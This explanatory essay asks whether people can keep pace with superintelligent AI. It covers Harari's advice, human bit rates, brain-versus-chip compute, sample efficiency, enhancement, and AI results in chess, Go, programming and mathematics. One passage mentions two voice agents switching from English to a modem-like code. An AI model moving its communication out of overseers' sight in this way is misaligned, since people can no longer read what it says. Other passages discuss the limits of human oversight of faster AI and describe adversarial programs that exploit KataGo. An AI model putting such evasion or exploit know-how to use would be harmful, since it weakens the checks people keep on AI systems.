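# Can People Keep Pace with Superintelligent AI, and What Stays Distinctively Human?

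## The claim that people should stop competing and know themselves

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, which raises the question of what would be left for people to do. One well-known answer is that people will lose any contest of calculation with machines, so they should stop competing and work on understanding themselves and deciding what they value. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, is most closely associated with this advice. Economists, engineers and philosophers have given other answers, and they disagree with Harari partly because they are answering a different question.

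The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute uses a similar standard in its petition to halt such systems. As CBS News explained in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* in September 2026, a superintelligent AI must significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that could do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough compute (the computing capacity AI runs on). An AGI need only do each job about as well as the person who holds it, and a shortage of chips could still keep it from doing every job at once.

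As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, often in teams, carrying out long chains of steps without a person directing each one. They beat most people at many separate intellectual tasks. Experts whom CBS News interviewed in September disagreed about how far this is from superintelligence. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, thinks AI is close to outsmarting people, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts superintelligence one to ten years away. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said current systems come nowhere near humans' general capabilities. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects full parity to take years if not decades, and said people are still better at multitasking. Mitchell's and West's doubts are about breadth, so they are compatible with AI being far ahead of people in particular fields. Progress has also been fast enough that any list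 of things only people can do needs a date.

### What Harari advised

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, began his argument with jobs. He wrote that AI competes with people in cognitive skills, as older machines did in manual ones, and that he knew of no third kind of skill in which people will always have an edge. He used chess as a warning. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a person working with a computer played better than a computer alone, but the programs improved until the human partner added nothing. In December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had learned the game in four hours by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a former computer champion, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Harari thought that human partners in policing, medicine and banking might also come to add nothing. Because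 AI systems can share what they know and update all at once, he thought it might make sense to replace a whole profession even where some individuals still did better than the machine.

His remedy was to match every dollar and minute spent on improving AI with a dollar and a minute spent on exploring and developing human consciousness. This rule for splitting a budget doesn't require anyone to give up on skill.

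Harari gave the advice "know yourself" in April 2019 at Stanford University, in a public conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that the journalist Nicholas Thompson published as *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*. He called it the oldest advice in philosophy. People who ignored Socrates or the Buddha only missed enlightenment, because no king had the technology to compete with them. Corporations and governments now do, and if they come to know people better than people know themselves, Harari said, "the game is over". Self-knowledge gives people more time, because their rivals then have more to learn about them. He was therefore recommending self-knowledge as a way to delay defeat in a competition that most people had not noticed, which fits badly with the slogan "stop competing and know yourself".

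By January 2026 Harari's reason had changed. In a World Economic Forum session in Davos, whose transcript Digital Watch published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that people have long defined themselves by their capacity to think. If thinking means putting words and other language tokens in order, he argued, AI already does it better than many people, and it will take over everything made of words, including law, books and the religions that rest on texts. But people who watch their own thinking also notice non-verbal feelings such as pain, fear or love, and Harari saw no evidence, "at least for now", that AIs feel anything. An AI may describe love better than any poet has, but its description is still only words. He therefore argued that whether people keep a place in the world depends on how much weight they give to non-verbal feelings and to embodied wisdom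 that they cannot put into words. If they go on defining themselves by verbal thought, he said, their identity will collapse. That October he spoke on stage in London, in a conversation The Nerve published as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), and said that everyone, religious or not, faces the question "what am I beyond the words?"

Harari also changed his mind about whether people can control AI. In 2018 he wrote that AI would probably always obey its human masters, and that the danger came from the masters. At Davos he compared AI to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad or commit murder, and he told the half-legendary story of Vortigern, the king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost the country to them. In an interview that Business Today reported in *Sapiens author warns*, he said his biggest fear was "collective dementia", in which people stop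 understanding the financial and legal systems that govern them, much as a cow can recognise a human but doesn't know that cattle markets exist.

Knowing oneself offers little protection against that, and Harari has not claimed otherwise. He has repeatedly added political demands to his advice about self-knowledge. In 2018 he wanted rules on who owns data, and in 2019 he wanted tools that work better in decentralised systems than in centralised ones. At Davos he urged leaders to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons that can own property and sue. In October he called for ending the race to superintelligence but keeping the AI that already helps in medicine and transport.

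### The argument in steps

Harari has never laid the argument out formally. A version definite enough to test, put together from the 2018 essay and the Davos talk, looks like this:

1. Machines will out-compute people: they will become better than the best humans at nearly all work that consists of processing information.
2. Whatever machines compute better loses its value as a human contribution.
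3. Self-knowledge, and the values that people settle on with its help, will not lose their value in this way.
4. People have limited time and effort and should spend them where the value will last.
5. So people should invest in self-knowledge and values, and stop trying to out-compute machines.

Premise 1 is a forecast about performance. The relevant evidence includes measurements of speed, scale and learning in brains and computers, and the results of open contests in games, mathematics and programming. Tests of empathy, creativity and judgement are relevant to the words "nearly all", because people most often expect to keep these abilities. The legal scholar Allan McCay (2018), in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*, identified an assumption behind Harari's forecast, that people are physical algorithms which something else can improve on in all respects.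 A run of machine victories makes this claim about what people are more plausible but doesn't prove it, because each victory covers one ability.

Premise 2 is doubtful as a general law. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the Davos session, said that people would value a robot faster than Usain Bolt less than they value Bolt, because spectators understand the struggle behind a human achievement. She expected to go on valuing Harari's books above a machine's for the same reason. Harari answered with the example of an investor choosing between a human adviser with a life story and an AI that has none but gives better advice. Both examples are convincing, but the investor cares mainly about the return, while the spectator wants to see a person do it. Evidence on what buyers pay for and what has happened to jobs can help settle how much of the economy resembles the investor's case. So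 can experiments that test whether a human partner still adds anything to an AI's work outside chess.

Premise 3 combines two claims. The first is that machines will never match people's knowledge of themselves. Psychologists can test this, and Harari himself doubts it, since his 2019 warning supposes that an algorithm could overtake a person's self-knowledge. If one did, premise 2 would imply that self-knowledge has no value either, because machines would be better at it. The second claim is that self-knowledge is worth having even when a machine knows you better. For example, someone who has come to understand why their marriage failed has something that a correct explanation from someone else would not have given them.

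I find only that second claim strong enough to carry the argument, and it creates a difficulty of its own.

If understanding can be worth having even when a machine understands better, then chess, poetry or mathematics done for love may also be worth doing when a machine does them better. In that case, people have no special reason to give them up and turn inward. Philosophical argument about worth has to settle this, because measurement can't.

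Whether premise 4 is good advice depends partly on timing. Harari told Tracey that people still think better than AI and need their critical thinking, but should prepare for the day when this stops being true. Skills learned now may be useful for years before then. Supervising AI or working on law and politics may decide who is in control afterwards. Evidence on whether these efforts are worthwhile includes experiments on people checking AI's work and the history of how workers gained political influence.

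### Four questions

People who argue about this advice often answer one question with evidence about another. Four need separate answers:

- Performance: can people match what AI does?
- Paid work: will anyone still pay for what people do?
- Control: can people direct, correct and stop AI systems?
- Worth: do human lives keep their value whatever the other answers are?

Chess shows that people can fall behind machines in performance without losing their income, control or worth. Programs overtook people long ago, and no grandmaster can now beat the best ones. Yet leading players still earn a living, because audiences want to watch people play. People also remain in control of the game. They write the rules, run the tournaments and look for cheats, and Harari noted in 2018 that judges grow suspicious when a player's move is exceptionally creative. Hardly anyone thinks that Kasparov's life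 was worth less after he lost to Deep Blue. But control is easier to keep in chess, because a chess program does nothing except play chess. A system that could also run a bank or write its own successor might give people a good income but no say.

### Rival positions

Economists who appeal to comparative advantage accept that AI may be better than people at every task (an absolute advantage). They point out that compute used for one task can't be used for another (an opportunity cost), so people can still find paid work in tasks for which AI's time is too valuable. This argument applies only to paid work and depends on compute staying scarce.

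Defenders of human oversight hold that people can control AI systems more capable than they are by monitoring the systems' work and keeping the power to correct or stop it. Harari objected in October 2026 that history and evolution offer no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. The objection is serious, although people help design AI systems, whereas chickens had no part in designing humans.

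Supporters of enhancement want to raise human abilities, through biology or personal AI, so that people can keep up. In 2019 Harari proposed something close to this, an AI "sidekick" that belongs to its user and studies them only to protect them from manipulation. Thompson objected that somebody else's AI might be more powerful, and Harari replied that the sidekick would at least know its owner better.

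The last position is that human worth never depended on being the best at anything. Tracey's remarks about the Olympics lend this some support, since people admire athletes even though many animals and machines can outperform them. Harari replied that people always knew cheetahs were faster and so never defined themselves by speed, whereas they do define themselves by thought. That may well explain why being surpassed at thinking would hurt more, but a loss can hurt people without making their lives worth less.

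## Speed, scale and learning in brains and machines

Harari's argument opens with the forecast that machines will out-compute people, which physical measurements can partly test. Machines are much faster than people and can apply much more computing to a problem, and their owners can copy them. People need less practice to learn something new, but researchers disagree about how much less and whether this advantage protects anyone's job.

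### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that a person working at full speed acts on about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits per second means choosing one of about a thousand equally likely options every second.

Typing shows how the sum works. An expert types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, and an English word has about 5 characters, which makes 10 keystrokes a second. Picking one key out of thirty or so would take about 5 bits if every key were equally likely. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and each new character carries only about 1 bit. So the rate is:

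2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Typing 120 words a minute is exceptional. The New York Times (2024) cited a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

Slow fingers could explain the low rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take in information before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so a competitor who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. A single light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit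 about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. People therefore act on roughly one in every hundred million bits that their senses could deliver.

Both numbers in that ratio are open to dispute. The billion is the capacity of the cone cells, which are only the first stage of vision. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for what the retina sends to the brain, which would cut the ratio to a million. The 10 is approximate, since the measurements Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. The rate may also depend on the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, derived a measure of how fast people process surprises while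 following a moving target, and found that it rose as the task got harder. A low rate could therefore mean that the task was easy. That explanation is less convincing for champions racing a clock, who have every reason to go as fast as they can.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which by their account engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* estimates that just describing a body's posture takes about 465 bits per second. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting standing and walking would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". So the objection matters much more for comparing people with robots than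 for comparing them with software that writes, calculates and advises.

At 5 bits per word, the rate used for typing, a language model that wrote 75 words a second would produce 375 bits per second. It would write faster than any person, but that wouldn't make it a better thinker. A chess grandmaster who spends five minutes choosing one of thirty legal moves produces only about 5 bits, yet the move may be brilliant. Zheng and Meister predicted that machines will excel at every task people do, because computing power keeps doubling. That doesn't follow from their measurements, which show only how slowly people act.

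### Computing power and energy

A fairer comparison would count the work a brain does internally. No one can measure that directly, but Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gathered the available estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main method multiplies the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses each second, between 10^13 and 10^15, by the 1 to 100 arithmetic operations a computer might need to imitate each signal's effect. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations per second (flops). He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 flops would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10%. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

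Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates AI computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion compares chips by their peak speed on paper, and that most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled during that year, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026.

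An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about twice that in the low-precision arithmetic Epoch uses for its conversion. On Carlsmith's central figure, then, one chip does about as much arithmetic as one brain. The uncertainty about the brain swamps every other uncertainty in the comparison:

| Flops needed to match one brain | Brains matched by 16 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
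| 10^13 | 1.6 billion |
| 10^15 | 16 million |
| 10^17 | 160,000 |
| 10^21 | 16 |

If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the 8 billion people alive have about 500 times the computing power of all the AI chips running at the end of 2025. Six more years of tripling would close that gap. Continued tripling is doubtful because spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could keep up their pace beyond the next few years only if AI transformed the economy. Economists use the same figures to estimate what an hour of human work would be worth if machines could do all the work people do.

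Carlsmith stressed that, besides speed, a computer needs enough memory, fast enough connections and, above all, software that nobody may know how to write, so these figures don't mean that 16 million artificial minds were at work in 2025. When he published, an ordinary research budget could cover a computer with 10^15 flops, yet AI was far less capable than it is now. AI has since improved through training as well as hardware.

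The brain's clearest physical advantage is its low energy use. It runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the demand of the world's AI chips in January 2026 at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is nearly 700 watts per H100-equivalent, more than 30 times what a brain uses. The brain's efficiency is impressive, but it gives workers little protection, because 700 watts costs only about $1.70 a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

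### Copying, parallel work and speed

A trained AI model is a file. Once a developer has paid to train it, a second copy costs only the chips to run it on, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. A thousand copies can work on a thousand cases at once, but a person's central thinking seems to follow only one strand at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all together would be an enormous advantage. Nobody knows why people can't think in parallel, but Meister told Scientific American that if they could have 1,000 thoughts at once, the gap between what they sense and what they act on wouldn't be so large.

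Parallel work speeds up AI development too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Software, unlike a brain, also gets faster when its owner buys better chips. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) notes that mammalian brains vary several thousandfold in volume, but their electrical rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies through evolution. One proposed explanation is that muscles contract at much the same speed in all mammals, so a brain would have gained nothing by issuing commands much faster.

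The last of these advantages is that AI systems can share what they learn more directly than people can, though people often overstate it. Brains don't share memories, so people have to exchange what they know through speech, writing or gesture, at the rates given above. Two AI systems can swap data directly, and Xie and Alanwar describe a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents discovered that they were both machines and switched from English to a modem-like code. But most AI products don't learn from each conversation. What one copy works out stays in that session unless the copy writes it down or the developer uses it to train the next version. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. And many jobs contain steps that extra copies can't shorten, such as waiting for a drug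 trial to finish.

### Learning from little data

Sample efficiency means how little data or practice a learner needs to become competent, and people measure better on it than AI models. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, compares the two in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Developers train leading AI models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. The human figure looks sound, since Xie and Alanwar report a range of 30 million to 400 million words by age 20.

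Patel found the same pattern in skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. Robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still struggle with complex, open-ended tasks.

One popular reply is that AI models are simply too small. A brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Larger models do learn more from each example, so perhaps a brain-sized one would learn as people do. Patel used the AI industry's own scaling laws to argue that it wouldn't. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size and its data. The best-known one, from a 2022 DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla, has this form:

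error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. Size and data have separate terms, so extra size can't reduce the error that comes from having too little data. When a developer splits a fixed amount of compute optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times the old value without raising the total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. Because a tenfold saving is far smaller than a gap of 50,000 times or more, he concludes that people are on a different curve.

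The algebra is right, but it extends to infinity a curve fitted to ordinary training runs, so it applies only to models trained that way. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests training enormously oversized models on small, carefully filtered datasets, with settings that discourage memorising, in the hope that they will generalise as people do. He calls the idea speculative, but if it worked, size would matter much more than the formula implies.

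Another reply is that the comparison is unfair because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to train the human brain. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored that much learning there. The genome actually holds even less, since each of its 3 billion bases carries 2 bits, and Zheng and Meister put the total at under a gigabyte. But a small genome could still contain a few assumptions that make learning much quicker, such as that the world consists of solid objects and of agents with goals. This is the best objection from evolution, and Patel's argument about storage doesn't refute it. In an online discussion with the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one participant cited a program whose designers had built in such assumptions, and which then learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently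 as people.

People also see and hear a great deal that isn't language, but this extra data doesn't explain why they learn so efficiently. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. But most of that data is repetitive, and blind people grow up without it and are just as intelligent. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind.

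The comparison with teenage drivers is weaker than it looks, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move. Byrnes accepts this and proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then drives a real car for 30 hours. He argues that no existing program would end up driving as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars that way. The writer he was answering estimated a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even that optimistic guess allows the machine hundreds of times more driving practice than the teenager had.

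Machines do best when the test starts after their general training has finished. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt (the text a user gives it) without any change to its parameters. Branwen notes that models have even learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a book about it, and he concludes that in like-for-like tests neural networks learn from small data roughly as well as people. Yet Patel observes that giving a trained model a lasting professional skill still takes hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes. He adds that one common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem twice. Models quickly learn whatever fits in a prompt but do not retain it after the session ends, and teaching them a lasting skill remains very expensive.

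That expense may not protect many jobs. By Patel's own account, inefficient training can still make business sense because the developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a model to prepare a certain kind of contract cost $10 million and customers used the skill a billion times, training would add one cent to each use. Training a model on every public software project can be worthwhile because everyone can then use it, even though a person who had to read that much to become a competent programmer would not be worth training.

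Sample efficiency should protect people longest in work where each case is new, examples are scarce and the worker has to learn on the job. Patel thinks software engineering contains a lot of such work, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He also says AI companies plan to remove this advantage by automating AI research first and having the automated researchers solve the learning problem. If the plan works, people will lose their main measured lead over AI.

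### Raising human abilities

Supporters of enhancement want to speed people up instead. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly for this reason, saying people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if all of them are present at once, but they come one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits per second with an implant, and that a telephone would work just as well.

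Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a machine, have so far been slower than hands and voices. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the calculation used for typing. Devices that need no surgery are slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), users of the Brainfingers device reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, against 4.8 to 6.4 with an ordinary mouse. These interfaces can greatly improve life for people who are paralysed, but a healthy person would lose speed by switching to one.

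Better hardware will raise those rates, but Jiang gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink as the number of electrodes grows. Extra electrodes record more brain activity and help software predict the next word, but they don't help the user decide what to say any faster. The user also has to recognise the decoded words as their own, because a word may be active in the brain when they are only reading it or have just decided not to say it. Skills are even harder to transfer. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of correcting errors, so writing it into someone else's brain wouldn't make that person a pianist.

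Jiang concedes that nobody has measured how fast people could express themselves if the body weren't in the way, so thought may be faster than speech or typing. Speech and reading run at 30 to 45 bits per second, so there may be room for a fourfold improvement over typing. Angle, of the implant maker Paradromics, doubts that implants will take people beyond the limits of thought, even though the company would gain from a more hopeful answer. An implant could also connect its user to an AI that did most of the thinking, but the extra speed would then be the AI's.

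The limit affects control as well as performance. Xie and Alanwar report an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for non-fiction. At that speed, a supervisor could read about 100,000 words in a seven-hour day. The model writing 75 words a second would produce that much in 22 minutes, so anyone who oversees such a system has to rely on samples, summaries or other machines.

Drugs would work soonest. Stimulants such as modafinil act within hours, but they give healthy people only small gains in attention and memory, and mostly help tired people perform closer to their usual level. A drug with a much larger effect would still have to be discovered, and new medicines commonly take ten years or more to reach patients. Implants for healthy people would also need years of trials, since regulators accept the risks of brain surgery far more readily for someone who can't speak than for someone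 healthy.

Genetic selection is the slowest way to raise human intelligence because the children have to grow up. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can already use genetic scores to choose among embryos, but these scores predict intelligence weakly, and picking the best of a handful would probably add a few IQ points. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory might add much more, but no one has done it in humans. An embryo chosen in December 2026 would turn twenty in 2047, about a decade after the end of the period in which the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence.

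## Contests in games, mathematics and programming

Open contests are a better guide to who does a task well than measurements of speed and computing power, because a fast machine can still play badly. The organisers fix the rules in advance, a clear score decides the winner, and nobody disputes the goal. Contests therefore give the cleanest evidence about performance, but they are also unlike most work, where people often disagree about what they are trying to achieve.

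### Chess and Go

Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by criteria its engineers had worked out with grandmasters. Kasparov resigned the second game of the rematch in a position that analysts later showed he could have drawn. He suspected that IBM had given the machine human help, which the company denied.

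Nobody would now expect a close match. Magnus Carlsen's 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached, while the best engines (chess programs) are rated around 3,600. In the Elo system, which chess uses for ratings, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score this much per game:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.017 per game, or fewer than two points from a hundred games. This is only a rough guide to how people would score against engines, because engines earn their ratings mainly by playing one another.

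Computers took longer to beat the best players at Go, because the game allows too many continuations for a program to search and nobody could write down what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from human games and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had given a probability of about 1 in 10,000 of being played. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0.

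### People playing with engines

Kasparov responded to his defeat by trying to combine human and computer play. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explained that the machines calculated equally well for both players, which cancelled his usual advantage.

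In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with engines, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three computers at once. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at making the engines look deeply into the right positions, and concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one.

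People still cite that tournament as proof that human-AI teams beat machines, but engines have since become far stronger. A human partner changes the result only by overruling the engine or choosing where it searches, and overruling it helps only if the human is right more often than the engine when they disagree. In 2005, engines misjudged enough positions that a careful amateur could catch some of the errors.

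Correspondence chess, in which games last for months and the rules allow engines, is the best place to look for a human contribution today. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. If strong players could regularly improve on their engines, they would beat opponents who merely copied an engine's moves. Whatever humans add is now too small to win many games. The draws don't prove that humans add nothing, though, because perfect play probably leads to a draw and a player who averted an occasional loss would be hard to detect. Researchers have also tested what humans add in medicine and other work where machines are less dominant.

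### What losing did to the players

Kasparov remained the top-rated human player until he retired in 2005. Lee Sedol took defeat harder, retiring in 2019 and telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Professionals who kept playing Go made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Once such programs appeared, professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good.

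One weakness of the method is that the program grading professionals' moves is similar to the programs they learn from. A professional who memorised the openings a program plays most often would score higher without understanding Go any better. But the programs beat professionals, so choosing moves closer to theirs does improve a player's game, even if it doesn't bring people close to the programs' level.

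Chess.com, the largest site for playing chess, passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many accounts are idle, and much of the growth came from the pandemic, the television series *The Queen's Gambit* and online streaming. Even so, unbeatable engines on every phone didn't put people off chess, for reasons that have more to do with what people value than with who wins.

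### A hole in a superhuman program

In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was otherwise a poor player. The program let KataGo build a ring around a group of the program's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save those stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and in February 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

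KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this type. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The repaired programs coped with the original attack, but newly trained attackers learned to beat them all, winning 91% of games against KataGo's own updated network. A program can therefore be far better than any person on average and still fail badly against someone who searches for its mistakes. This gives people little reason for optimism about Go, since it took a machine to find the weakness, but it matters a great deal to anyone relying on a superhuman system that others want to attack.

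### Programming and Olympiad problems

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three university students five hours to solve about a dozen problems. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12, the best human team solved 11 and Google's system solved 10. Each human team shared one computer, while the AI systems had no comparable limit on compute, so the result compares how much each side could solve in five hours, not how efficiently each side worked.

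Several AI models solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026 that their systems had scored 100% on that year's paper, AFP reported. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Because the exam has a maximum mark, these scores can't show how far ahead any contestant is. Measuring that would require problems that nobody has solved.

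### Open mathematical problems

Olympiad problems have known answers, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) noted that success on them didn't guarantee important results in research. Important research results followed within months. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim in geometry. In September its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on it with the company's model, Claude.

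Experts had not expected this. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and had posed about 4,000 problems in all, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems posed. That figure is a lower bound on what the model could solve, because it mostly received one prompt per problem and used about three hours of ordinary compute per solution, as the blogger thezvi (2026) described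 in *New Math from OpenAI*. A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI chose the problems and, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), didn't say which ones the model failed to solve.

A list that someone else drew up beforehand gives a fairer test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggested counting solutions to problems on established lists in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), though it called the measure crude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for one year was four. Papers may well mention problems for reasons other than difficulty, but those mentions came before anyone knew which problems AI could solve.

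Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. This contradicts some sceptics' view that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. They had reasoned that a computer can try many candidates and that one success disproves a conjecture.

Computers check each step of many of these proofs using a language called Lean, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* described a website where agents sometimes produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. This risk is serious for thousands of obscure questions but much smaller for the Riemann hypothesis, because many experts can inspect its statement. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent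 mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

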